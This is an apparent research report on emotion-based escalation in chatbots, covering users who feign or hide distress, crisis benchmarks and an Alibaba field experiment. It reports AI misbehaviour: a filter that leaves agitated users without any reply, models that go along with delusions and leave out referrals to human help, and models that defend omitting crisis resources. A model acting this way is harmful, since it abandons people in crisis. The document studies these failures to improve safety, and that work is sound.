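There is little direct evidence that users feign anger to reach a human, and much of it is anecdotal. The Next Web's *Want to get through to a human quicker on Apple's support line* (2012) reported that Apple's telephone system listened for signs of distress and that swearing at it got callers through to a person. HuffPost UK's *This Trick Lets Americans Bypass Those Awful Automated Phone Systems* describes how the journalist Casey Newton, annoyed by a long advert on the pharmacy chain Walgreens' phone line, shouted an expletive and was instantly transferred. Newton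 wasn't feigning annoyance, at least the first time. The story also doesn't establish that the system detected anger, because a menu may transfer any caller whose words it can't interpret.

Surveys have the same problem. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, which sells AI customer service. More than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot, and 17% had resorted to swearing. The poll didn't separate people who swore as a tactic from people who had lost their temper.

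There is better evidence that other kinds of pretence work. For Tom's Guide's *The 5 fastest ways to get past AI customer service chatbots*, the journalist Amanda Caswell spent a week trying tricks on companies' bots. A plain request for a human worked on six of ten. She reached a person fastest by falsely saying she wanted to cancel her account, and then explained her real problem. Silence or gibberish worked only twice, and one company's bot hung up on her. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that a calm user may not need to feign anger to game a system. Users can abuse a trigger based on business risk, such as a threat to cancel, in the same way as one based on emotion.

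*Chatbots in Disguise* comes closest to a controlled test of feigned emotion. It describes two laboratory experiments on complaints to a food delivery platform. Participants dealt with a chatbot, an agent based on ChatGPT, a human, or an agent whose identity the platform did not disclose. Those in the undisclosed group reported less negative emotion than the others but expressed more of it. Feigning would produce such a gap, but the gap appeared only when participants did not know what they were talking to. The experiments also varied the agent's identity, not the reward for anger.

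Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they told users that expressing anger brings in a human and counted how many calm users feigned it, so the 10% in the calculation above is an assumption. A company could estimate the real share by telling a random half of its users about the rule and later asking all users how frustrated they had been. If the informed half sounded angrier but reported no more frustration, the difference in expressed anger would be an estimate of feigning.

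### Hiding distress from the trigger

A user in crisis who writes to a chatbot about suicide might want to be heard, but might also fear that a flag will lead to a stranger reading the conversation or a parent getting a call. They will write openly only if the help they expect matters more to them than that risk. Users who conceal their distress go unflagged, which lowers recall, and calm users who feign distress lower precision by adding false positives.

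In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the detector has 90% recall. If 30% of the 1,500 stop writing openly once they learn that a flag may lead to a notification, the detector finds 945 people instead of 1,350. Its recall among everyone in crisis falls to 63%, but a test on labelled conversations would still give 90%, because labellers would not recognise the 450 who stopped writing openly. The company might even conclude from the drop in flags that fewer users were in crisis.

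Those 450 people also lose any benefit they were getting from the conversation. A notification rule therefore has to help the people it still reaches enough to make up for that loss. The 30% figure is invented, and no trial has measured how many chatbot users would fall silent, but patients do hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, so the risk is serious.

Loss of privacy can also drive people elsewhere. For *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, Pather, Mash and van Hoving (2025) interviewed 20 South African doctors about why people with minor conditions come to emergency departments. One reason was confidentiality. A doctor described patients with gonorrhoea who avoided the local clinic because an aunt worked there, and came to the hospital, where they knew nobody. These patients still got care, but a chatbot user who leaves for the same reason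 may end up with a service that has no human oversight.

Keeping the rule secret is a poor solution, because users find out, as they did with the telephone menus. A company can reduce users' fear by limiting what a flag does. It could have the chatbot offer a conversation with a human, which the user may decline, and notify outsiders only when there is immediate danger. It should tell users about these limits in advance. Some users will still hide their distress, but fewer would have reason to than under a vague warning that staff may act on anything they write.

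The same applies to anger if a company uses the flags to identify abusive customers. Users who know this will suppress their frustration, and the detector will miss people whose problems the company could have fixed.

### Remedies against gaming

The simplest remedy is to let any user who asks talk to a human. If the 90 feigners in the example could ask, staff would handle 251 conversations instead of 233, and the precision of the emotional flags would return to 50%. Users who ask can also say what they want without feigning emotion.

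Letting users reach staff whenever they ask could raise costs, because many calm users who would never have feigned anger might ask too. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) compares the chatbot to a gatekeeper, like a nurse or a receptionist, who handles some requests and passes on the rest. Free access to staff gives up part of the money this saves. But not everyone wants to skip the chatbot. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87% called the option of a human essential, and 50% said that generative AI made their interactions easier.

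QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* describes research by Paula Dootson and Yu-Shan Huang in which customers were more likely to become aggressive after a chatbot failed if they learned only late in the conversation that a human was available. The researchers advise companies to mention the option early. However, the effect reversed for customers who felt highly involved in the service, perhaps because an early mention suggested that the company had people available and had chosen not to start with one. Letting users ask openly for a human removes the incentive to feign anger only if those who ask wait no longer than those flagged as angry.

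A second remedy is to let an emotional flag change only the chatbot's tone. Few people would feign anger to get an apology, and a mistaken flag would do little harm. A gentler answer may be enough for mild frustration, but it doesn't help someone who needs a refund the chatbot cannot issue. Repeated sympathy without a solution could make that person angrier.

The company could instead require an outcome signal, such as two failed answers, before it acts on anger. Suppose 70% of the flagged frustrated users meet that requirement, compared with 10% of the flagged calm users, including the feigners. Of the 233 flags, about 71 remain, and 56 of those are correct. Precision rises from 34% to 79%, but recall falls from 80% to 56%. The 24 frustrated users who are no longer flagged include any whose failed answers were logged as successes.

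Users can fake some outcome signals too. Caswell found that restating the request for a human after two failed replies almost always produced a transfer, so a user could get one by rejecting good answers. A late delivery or a declined payment in the company's own records is much harder to invent. Emergency triage has the same weakness. The score that South African hospitals use combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature with a rating of the patient's mobility. One doctor told Pather and colleagues about patients who arrived slumped in a wheelchair, apparently unable to speak, and moved to an ordinary chair as soon as the nurse had triaged them. The doctors thought a main reason for non-urgent visits was lack of access to ordinary clinics, where the wait could be three to six weeks. Better access might therefore reduce the faking more than a stricter score would.

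Finally, a company can limit how far anger moves someone up the queue, though this idea seems to be untested. Suppose one employee spends six minutes on each conversation, and a calm user has three people ahead of them, an 18-minute wait. If five angry users arrive later and all go first, the wait becomes 48 minutes. If the company lets at most two people overtake anyone, the wait becomes 30 minutes. Giving angry users priority adds no staff time, so the time they save is added to other users' waits. Those other users include polite people with urgent problems and honest people who would not feign anger.

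Such a cap shouldn't apply to a suicidal crisis, where a few minutes may matter. This exemption makes a crisis the most valuable claim to fake. A company can remove most of the incentive by sending these users to trained crisis staff who can't issue refunds.

A maximum wait would also protect quiet users, but only with enough staff to meet it. The South African guideline sets a four-hour target for non-urgent patients, but a doctor at one hospital said waits of 16 hours or more were not unusual. Another patient, a young person with abdominal cramps, received the lowest priority, gave up waiting and went to a general practitioner. The patient was brought back the same day and was dead on arrival. A chatbot's queue needs a way to catch such mistakes, for example by asking waiting users whether their problem has become more urgent.

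## Crisis simulations and clinical records: distress that is not voiced

A dissatisfied user can close the chat without writing anything more, leaving an emotional trigger nothing to detect. In the Tohoku test, 50 of 157 English conversations ended this way, so even a perfect detector of users' reactions would have found dissatisfaction in at most 68% of the 157. The users were talking to ChatGPT, so the share may differ in customer service.

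A company could treat a silent departure as a sign of dissatisfaction, but satisfied users also leave without comment. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, and half of them leave silently, as do 90% of the other 800. Then 100 of the 820 silent departures (12%) involve a dissatisfied user, which is below the base rate of 20%, so silence would be slight evidence that the user was satisfied.

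Silence is more informative when combined with an outcome signal, such as whether the user finished the task. In an invented example, 70% of the silent dissatisfied users and 10% of the silent satisfied ones leave a task unfinished. Of the 142 users who leave silently with an unfinished task, 70 (49%) are dissatisfied. But once the user has gone, nobody can take over the conversation, so the company has to call or write to them. It could act sooner by treating a long pause after a failed answer as a warning, although a user may also pause to look for an order number.

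Leaving can have worse consequences when the user is in crisis, because the chatbot can no longer direct them to help. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test in which a language model plays people with different levels of suicide risk and talks to the chatbot under evaluation. In early versions, the simulated users thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then told them to end the conversation if they expected no more useful information, and many quit in apparent frustration. The simulation can't show how often real people would do the same.

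### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents knew about her poor sleep, anxiety and depression, but they, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had confided in ChatGPT, in exchanges that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her family learned of the conversations months after her death.

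ChatGPT recommended 988, the American suicide and crisis line, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to connect with a human trained to assess suicide risk. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. One case can't show what difference a human would have made, or whether Rottenberg would have written so openly if she had expected the chatbot to alert someone.

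Distress can go without help because the user doesn't express it, the system doesn't recognise it, or the system recognises it but does too little. Rottenberg expressed suicidal thoughts in writing to ChatGPT but not to her therapist. ChatGPT responded to at least some of them but left it to her to seek help. Better detection would have helped her only if it had led to more than another recommendation.

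### Distress that users do not express

Clinicians also depend on what patients tell them. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 later died by suicide. Each study recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. In the table, expressing such thoughts counts as a positive test for later suicide.

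| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients | 46% | 19% | 3.9% |
| Other settings, such as general practice, prisons and the military | 22% | 4% | 0.3% |
| All studies | 41% | 14% | 1.7% |

About 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. Outside psychiatry, the figure was nearly 80%. Precision is low mainly because suicide is rare, as in the calculations for one million users above.

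These figures don't measure concealment. Not expressing a suicidal thought is different from denying it, and most of the studies were unclear about how researchers had established whether someone had such thoughts. Suicidal thoughts can also come and go quickly, while many of the studies followed people for years. McHugh and colleagues think people who had not expressed such thoughts earlier probably developed them closer to their death. Recall also ranged from 0% to 97% between studies.

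A chatbot might do better or worse than these assessments. Most of its users are not psychiatric patients, which suggests that the lower recall of 22% would apply. But some people may use it every day, including when suicidal thoughts arise, and some tell it things they tell nobody else. McHugh and colleagues leave open whether more frequent or more recent measurements would predict suicide better.

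Asking directly doesn't guarantee an answer either. In VERA-MH, the simulated users differ in how readily they disclose their thoughts. If the chatbot notices a possible risk and asks about it, but the user denies any suicidal thoughts, the judge marks guidance to human care as "not relevant" and leaves the conversation out of that score. This is fair to a chatbot that asked the right question. But McHugh and colleagues warn clinicians that distressed patients without suicidal thoughts may still be at elevated risk, and a chatbot could mention human help after a denial with little downside.

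Audits of real conversations can't count distress that users don't express either. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. A classifier separate from Ash's conversational model monitors what users write. Its first stage aims to catch as many risky messages as possible, and a language model then checks each flag. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and direct routes to human support.

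To find cases the classifier had missed, the team had another language model judge every conversation four times. Psychologists then read conversations that this model had flagged and the classifier had not. They found three cases involving self-harm in which the user had received no crisis resources, and no such cases involving suicide risk. The three cases were 0.38% of the conversations the model had flagged, which implies that it flagged about 790.

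This is a good result for a deployed product, but the psychologists never saw conversations that neither the judge nor the classifier had flagged. For the second half of the sample, they read only the conversations that the judge had flagged at least three times out of four. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their failure rate a lower bound. A user who kept suicidal thoughts out of the chat would count as a correct negative. A company can help such users only with measures that need no detection, such as an always visible way to reach a human.

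### Distress that models do not recognise

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when the conversation does contain signs of a crisis. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations on subjects ranging from grief to suicide planning. Almost all have one or three user messages. The team ran each of 25 models three times on every conversation.

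Each conversation has its own list of criteria for a good reply, about ten on average, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added many of their own. Three other language models then judged by majority vote whether the last reply met each criterion. Their verdicts agreed with those of individual clinicians (kappa 0.73) more than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.64).

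The median model met 82.5% of the weighted criteria for identifying the crisis. The best met 93.3%, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%. A conversation can have several of these criteria, and models met all of them less often, in about 68% of conversations (36,337 of 53,475), judging by the paper's totals.

The other 32% may include replies from models that recognised the crisis without naming it. A criterion might require the reply to identify a possible suicide attempt, but the guidelines did not settle whether the reply had to name it or could simply act on it. The clinicians agreed on only 75% of their identification judgments, the lowest rate for any part of the test.

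Distress should be harder to recognise when users don't express it in openly emotional language. It is implicit in this way in 165 of the 718 conversations (23%). In an illustrative example, the user writes that everything feels heavy and asks "whats even the point of trying anymore". Rein and colleagues don't report separate model scores for implicit and explicit distress, so their results don't show how much accuracy falls when distress is implicit. The clinicians agreed on identification slightly more often when distress was implicit (79%) than when it was explicit (74%), so subtle wording was not the main source of their disagreement.

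*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) provides qualitative evidence of this weakness. The audit covered five models and 2,046 inputs from public mental health datasets. Each model answered without any earlier messages, and GPT-4o-mini then rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share of replies rated 1 ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5-nano to 2.79% for Grok-4-fast. On inputs about self-harm, Grok-4-fast's share was 17.5%.

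All five models had trouble with indirect messages, especially requests for information that would be dangerous to someone in crisis. They tended to answer these neutrally and factually, and made little or no attempt to find out whether the user was at risk. The risk may have been harder to judge than in a real chat because there were no earlier messages. The same question could be alarming after ten messages of despair but harmless in a conversation about a crime novel's plot.

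GeekWire describes a similar pattern in mPACT, a benchmark from the startup mpathic in which clinicians scored every reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed well on suicide risk when the signals were obvious but was weaker on subtle early signs. In another conversation, a user casually mentioned a clear sign of disordered eating, and the model called it a "smart mom move".

Experts don't always agree on what a crisis is either. Four experts labelled 206 of the inputs in Arnaiz-Rodriguez's dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.55. When one expert labelled an input as an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. A detector's threshold therefore depends partly on whose definition of a crisis the detector was trained on.

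### Recognition without enough action

A model may classify a message correctly when asked to assess it, but reply to it as if nothing were wrong. Arnaiz-Rodriguez observed this with some of the indirect messages. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar gap in longer conversations, using 30 simulated users based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Each user had two versions with the same growing distress, one of which also held a delusional belief, for example that the AI was sentient or that they had a spiritual mission.

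In the last four of each conversation's 16 turns, the user disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm others. When the team prompted models to assess the user's distress before replying, they rated it "moderate", matching the script, in 94–100% of these turns without the delusion and 88–99% with it. The delusion therefore had little effect on whether models could recognise distress when asked.

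The delusion had a much larger effect on whether some models directed the user to professional or social support. When not prompted to assess distress, OLMo-3-7B suggested such support at least once during the last four turns in 66% of conversations without the delusion and 22% with it. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 37% to 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user was delusional.

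Aquilina and colleagues call this a gap between recognition and intervention, but they measured the two under different conditions. The models that failed to intervene had not first been asked to assess distress, so they may not have assessed it at all. Prompting models to assess distress raised the odds of an intervention by a factor of 1.88 overall, which supports this explanation. But it did not specifically restore interventions for delusional users, so an explicit assessment can't be the whole solution.

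Another explanation is that the models had gone along with the delusion for too long. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer interventions (correlation −0.44). In the matched conversations without delusions, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). Validating the user's emotions was associated with fewer interventions in both sets of conversations. These correlations don't prove that accepting the premises caused the failures.

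DistressBench measured recognition from the model's reply. In conversations where the model met every identification criterion, 35.3% of final replies still missed at least one resource action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service or taking a safety step. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest, and it hardly varied with reply length.

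Most of these replies were incomplete but still somewhat useful. Rein and colleagues used a language model to code a random sample of 200 conversations with such an omission, and checked part of the coding by hand.

| What the model offered | Share of the 200 conversations |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
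| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere in the conversation | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route to human help at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is representative, the models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations they had fully recognised (5.5% of 35.3%). In 21% of the sampled conversations with several turns, the model offered a route earlier but left it out of its final reply. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although a user might remember the earlier advice.

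Some omissions may also reflect a different judgment of what helps. Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply next to one that met a criterion they had failed. Once told the criterion, the models could usually pick out the reply that met it. But they had not judged that reply to be the better message for criteria that made up 85% of the scoring weight they had lost. Where the missing item was a resource, 39% of the models' justifications defended leaving it out.

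This defence is sometimes plausible. A crisis number in every reply could feel dismissive to someone who wants to talk about grief, but leaving it out could endanger someone planning suicide. The experiment can't show which omissions were right. It also compared finished replies, so it doesn't show why the models originally omitted the resources.

### How the tests compare

Kate Bentley and colleagues applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models. Rein and colleagues report that detection was the strongest area, while no model scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care. In DistressBench, the median model met 70.3% of the criteria for resources. Scoring may explain part of this difference, because DistressBench gives partial credit for each criterion, while VERA-MH gives its top rating only if the judge finds none of the listed faults.

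The tests also differ in who plays the user and in what they count as recognition and action.

| Source | The user's side | Recognition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | Fixed messages by clinicians, usually one or three | The reply meets the criteria for identifying the crisis | The reply gives the specified resources |
| Belli and colleagues | A language model playing 100 personas, up to 30 turns | The chatbot notices a possible risk and asks about it | The chatbot guides the user to human support |
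| Aquilina and colleagues | A language model playing 30 personas, 16 turns | The model rates the distress when prompted | The reply directs the user to support |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez | Single inputs from public datasets | Models label the type of crisis in a separate task | A judge rates the whole reply |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Real users of Ash | The classifier or the conversational model responds to the risk | The user receives crisis resources |

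Fixed messages let researchers compare models on the same text, but the user can't react to a poor reply. Simulated users can react, but a language model generates their reactions. Real conversations avoid both problems, but nobody knows how many crises they contain. Despite these limits, the tests consistently show that a model can recognise distress and still respond inadequately.

None of these tests measures escalation to a human. VERA-MH excludes handoffs outside the chat by design, and the other tests count crisis resources that the user must choose to use. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score while always leaving it to the person in crisis to seek help.

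A company could close part of this gap by separating detection from the reply. In Ash, the classifier displays its banner even if the conversational model continues as normal. A similar rule could send the conversation to a human reviewer. The referral would still depend on the classifier, but not on the chatbot's choice of words.

Aquilina and colleagues had four models check for delusions and then write guidance for their own reply, which made them less likely to confirm the user's delusion. But OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages without delusions. If these checks had triggered human review, reviewers would have missed most of the delusional messages sent to OLMo and received many false alarms from Llama.

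Fixing one of the three causes of missed distress helps less while the others remain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all users in crisis express it in the chat. At DistressBench's rates, models would fully recognise 68% of those cases and provide every specified resource in 65% of the cases they recognised, so 22% of all users in crisis would get a complete response. Perfect recognition would raise this to 32%, assuming models acted equally well on the cases they now miss, and perfect action would raise it to 34%. Both together would raise it to only 50%, because the other half of users never expressed their distress.

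### No reply to agitated users

In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned no text at all in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%). The blanks were concentrated in a few subjects.

| Subject of the conversation | Share of final replies that were blank |
|---|---|
| Escalation pattern | 34.2% (39 of 114) |
| Trauma-triggered distress | 20.7% (18 of 87) |
| Uncontrolled anger | 15.3% (17 of 111) |
| Psychosis | 13.0% (14 of 108) |
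| Suicidal thoughts | 0.8% (1 of 120) |
| Suicide planning and preparation | 0.8% (1 of 120) |

The benchmark uses "escalation pattern" to mean a kind of user distress, not a handoff. Rein and colleagues conclude that an automatic filter reacted to agitation and hostile language rather than to danger. Agitated users often got no answer, while users who disclosed a suicide plan almost always got one.

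There is strong evidence that a filter caused the blanks. The blank replies were logged with a content-filter flag and came back in a median of 2.7 seconds, versus 16.8 seconds for real answers. In 46 conversations the final reply was blank in all three runs, and the blanks fell at the same points each time, even though the model's wording varied between runs when it did answer. Claude Sonnet 5 answered all the affected conversations through the same connection.

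The team couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to the model's provider or to the service they used to access it, so people using the consumer app may not encounter it. The 7.5% is also an upper bound, because the test kept each blank in the conversation and another usually followed. But most runs of blanks began with the first reply, so this carryover doesn't explain the pattern across subjects. The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, returned blanks in 1.7% of attempts.

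It is less certain that agitation itself set off the filter. The published rates imply that about 105 of the 162 blanks came from conversations labelled as at the planning stage of harm, but conversations about planning suicide almost never had a blank. The filter may therefore have reacted to signs of planned violence against other people, which would be more likely in angry conversations. Rein and colleagues don't test this explanation. Even if it's correct, silence would be a poor response, because someone who may hurt another person also needs a human's attention.

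DistressBench gives these blank responses zero, on the grounds that someone in crisis experiences silence as abandonment, whereas a test that rewards refusals would count them as safe. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) similarly raises the concern that chatbots that withdraw when a user expresses suicidal thoughts may discourage the user from seeking further help. If a filter has to stop the model from answering, the company could show a fixed message with a way to reach a human and queue the conversation for review.

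## A field experiment: emotional and technical escalations at Alibaba

The Alibaba experiment by Wang and colleagues, unlike the tests described so far, measured what happened after a human took over. Workers who took over from an AI agent preserved service quality when an algorithm had escalated the chat for a technical reason, but were much less successful when it had escalated because of the customer's emotion. When workers took over earlier on their own initiative, the results were mixed but generally better than after emotional escalations.

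### How the experiment worked

Alibaba ran the experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace, with 647 remote gig workers who answer customers by chat. It randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent and 345 to keep handling every chat themselves. Nobody used the agent from 1 to 14 August, and the 302 supervised it from 15 to 31 August, so the researchers could compare how each group's results changed. The data cover 680,676 chats.

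Only 5.8% of these chats involved the standardised requests that the agent could take, and more than half of those were about payments. A language model identified the customer's problem, asked questions and proposed a solution from the company's standard procedures. The supervising workers handled all other requests themselves. They had about three chats open at once and could not watch the agent continuously, so two algorithms also monitored it.

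One algorithm triggered an emotional escalation when it detected frustration or other negative emotions in the customer's wording. It also did so when customers doubted the identity or competence of whoever was serving them, so some of the customers it escalated may have been suspicious rather than angry. The other algorithm triggered a technical escalation when the customer's request went beyond what the agent could handle. Workers could also take over on their own judgment. In all three cases, the worker then finished the chat. Wang and colleagues don't report the precision or recall of either algorithm.

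Unlike most outcome triggers, the technical trigger doesn't count errors. A customer who asks about a payment and then about a damaged parcel could set it off before the agent has given a bad answer. The experiment therefore mainly compares frustrated customers with customers who asked for something outside the agent's scope, and it provides less evidence about triggers that respond to repeated failure.

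### Results by type of escalation

Across all standardised requests, having staff supervise the AI agent instead of answering customers themselves shortened chats by about 15% and lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted the company again about the same issue within seven days did not clearly change.

To separate the types of escalation, the researchers took 11,069 chats that the agent had started and matched them with similar chats that workers in the other group had handled from beginning to end. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

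| Type of chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 (44%) | +21% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 954 (9%) | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker's own takeover | 1,362 (12%) | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35%) | −48% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.86 |

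The durations are converted from the published logarithmic coefficients. The paper reports those coefficients directly as percentages, which gives 41% instead of 50% for emotional escalations.

Emotional escalations clearly had worse results than technical ones. The difference of six percentage points in repeat contacts means that about 57 more of the 954 customers had to contact the company again. The advantage of workers' own takeovers over emotional escalations is less certain. The nine-point gap in repeat contacts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.4 gap in ratings could be, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18.

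The chats without any escalation are the most surprising, because their ratings fell almost as much as those after emotional escalations. Since there were four times as many of them, they account for about two thirds of the total loss in ratings, compared with 18% for emotional escalations. (This multiplies each loss by the number of chats, and assumes that customers who left no rating felt the same as those who did.)

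Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to how the agent communicated, because these customers were no more likely to contact the company again. Some customers may also have been dissatisfied without showing it, so neither the algorithm nor the worker noticed. Either way, most of the loss in satisfaction occurred in chats that the emotional trigger never flagged.

### Harder cases

Random assignment makes the overall effects credible, including the 0.41 drop in ratings. It doesn't do the same for the differences between types of escalation, because customer frustration wasn't randomly assigned. The researchers tried to compensate by matching chats on twelve variables, which covered the customer's history, the worker's past performance, the kind of problem, and the negative sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message as rated by a language model.

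The matching does rule out initial anger as an explanation. The first messages in chats that ended in an emotional escalation averaged 1.73 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extremely negative), slightly below the 1.84 for technical escalations.

However, the first message doesn't show what happened later. An emotional escalation occurs only if the customer seems frustrated during the chat, whereas the matched human chats also include customers who stayed calm. As an invented example, suppose 10% of customers become frustrated no matter who serves them and rate the chat 2.0, while the rest rate it 3.7. The escalated chats would average 2.0 and their matches about 3.5. That 1.5-point gap would appear even if neither the agent nor the handover did any harm. A bias of this kind probably explains part of the 0.93.

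The bias should work in the opposite direction for chats without escalation. Nobody detected a problem in these chats, so they should have gone better than their matches, which include some difficult cases. Their lower ratings therefore strengthen the conclusion that customers disliked something about the agent itself. Some of the damage in emotional escalations may also come from this dislike and have little to do with the worker who took over.

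Another weakness of the ratings is that customers rated only 17% of all chats. The overall rate was similar for both groups of workers, but in the comparison for emotional escalations it was 23%, or 446 ratings across both sides. If customers rated the usual 17% of the matched human chats, they must have rated about 30% of the escalated ones. Angry customers may be more likely to leave a rating, in which case the loss across all 954 escalated chats was smaller than 0.93. Repeat contacts don't have this problem because the company recorded them for every chat, and they also indicate a worse result.

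### Compared with what?

The experiment didn't measure *b*, the loss that a human would avert. A company deciding whether to escalate needs to know what would happen if the agent continued alone, but the matched chats show only what happens when a human handles the whole chat from the start.

A handover could help a furious customer a lot and still leave them less satisfied than someone who dealt only with a human. For example, suppose the customer's rating would have been 1.5 with the agent alone, 2.5 after a handover and 3.5 with a human throughout. The handover raises the rating by one point, but the experiment's comparison would show a one-point loss. A technical escalation that leaves the customer as satisfied as human-only service might gain less, if the agent alone would have done reasonably well. The results therefore don't justify switching off the emotional trigger.

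Alibaba could measure *b* by randomly ignoring a small share of emotional flags and comparing those chats with the flagged chats it escalates. This would be defensible for ordinary frustration, as long as customers could still ask for a human, but unacceptable for signs of suicidal crisis.

The agent's age also limits how far the results apply to current systems. Alibaba developed it in May 2024, and nearly two thirds of its chats ended up with a human. A current model would probably fail less often and might recognise frustration sooner. But the customers who still needed a human might have more difficult problems, so it's hard to predict whether the gap between emotional and technical escalations would shrink.

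### Late timing

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after negative sentiment had built up. Technical escalations and takeovers that workers initiated themselves came much earlier, when customers were still only moderately negative. The paper reports timing relative to the length of the chat, but its averages also allow a rough estimate in rounds, where a round is one exchange of messages between the customer and whoever is serving them.

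| Type of escalation | Rounds with the agent | Rounds with the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 3 | 5.5 |
| Worker's own takeover | about 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Emotional | about 7 | 5.1 |

The average Taobao chat has seven rounds, so customers in an emotional escalation had already gone through a full chat's worth of rounds with the agent before a worker joined. Those rounds probably explain much of the extra duration, because the worker's part was about as long as in other escalations.

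Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention keeps a chat recoverable. This fits the harm from delay described in the theory section, and the takeovers that workers initiated themselves seem to support it. But workers chose which chats to take over, and may have preferred those they knew how to fix. Alibaba's records don't separate these takeovers into emotional and technical cases, and the researchers found both kinds when they read the chats. If many were technical, that may be why they went well.

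The workers who intervened on their own may also have had more attention to spare. Before the agent was introduced, they had handled an average of 2.65 chats at once, compared with 2.96 for the workers who received emotional escalations. Telling all workers to intervene earlier might therefore achieve little unless they also had fewer chats to watch.

A direct test would randomly vary how sensitive the emotional trigger is. Half of the chats could escalate at the first mild complaint and the other half only at clear anger. The company would then compare all chats in each half, not just the escalated ones, because a more sensitive trigger also escalates chats with calmer customers. It would also need to count the extra staff time, since some mildly annoyed customers would have recovered without help.

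The study by Huang and Dootson described earlier varied when customers learned that a human was available, rather than when one took over. Most customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned this late. According to QUT, the researchers link the effect to "emotion-focused coping", in which people try to manage their feelings instead of solving the problem.

However, early disclosure can increase employees' workload. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) studied services in which a chatbot and human employees share one chat window. In a randomised field experiment and an online experiment, they told some customers that humans were involved. Those customers wrote in a style closer to the one they would use with a person, because they wanted to make a good impression. The chatbot could then handle fewer requests automatically and passed more to employees.

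This change in style could also affect an emotional trigger. Customers who know that an employee may read their messages might complain more politely, so a company would have to retest a detector that it tuned on chats without disclosure.

### Worker effort after the handover

Late timing may have affected the workers as well as the customers. The researchers measured what workers did after taking over, using chat logs and a language model that scored the content of their messages. Two research assistants scored samples of 500 chats using the same instructions, and their scores agreed closely with the model's (kappa of 0.86 to 0.90 for these measures).

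| After the handover | Technical | Worker's own takeover | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Worker's share of all rounds | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Average reply delay (seconds) | 20.0 | 18.7 | 21.0 |
| Seeking information (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Providing a solution (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| Chats with proactive communication | 58% | 57% | 44% |

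After emotional escalations, workers wrote less, asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, though they were just as empathetic as in other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is a form of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. A worker who takes over a chat with a furious customer after seven fruitless rounds may decide that it can't be saved.

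Some of these measures are weak evidence of low effort. The worker's share of rounds is lower mainly because the agent had already used so many. The one-second difference in reply delay between emotional and technical escalations is within the margin of error. The number of messages and the content scores are more convincing, especially the drop in proactive communication, such as volunteering an explanation or following up.

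Even these differences could have other causes. After seven rounds, the agent may already have asked for the order number and a screenshot, leaving the worker less to ask. A customer who has given up may send short replies that give the worker little to respond to. The language model that scored the chats was also instructed to give lower marks when a chat contained little evidence, which could penalise short exchanges.

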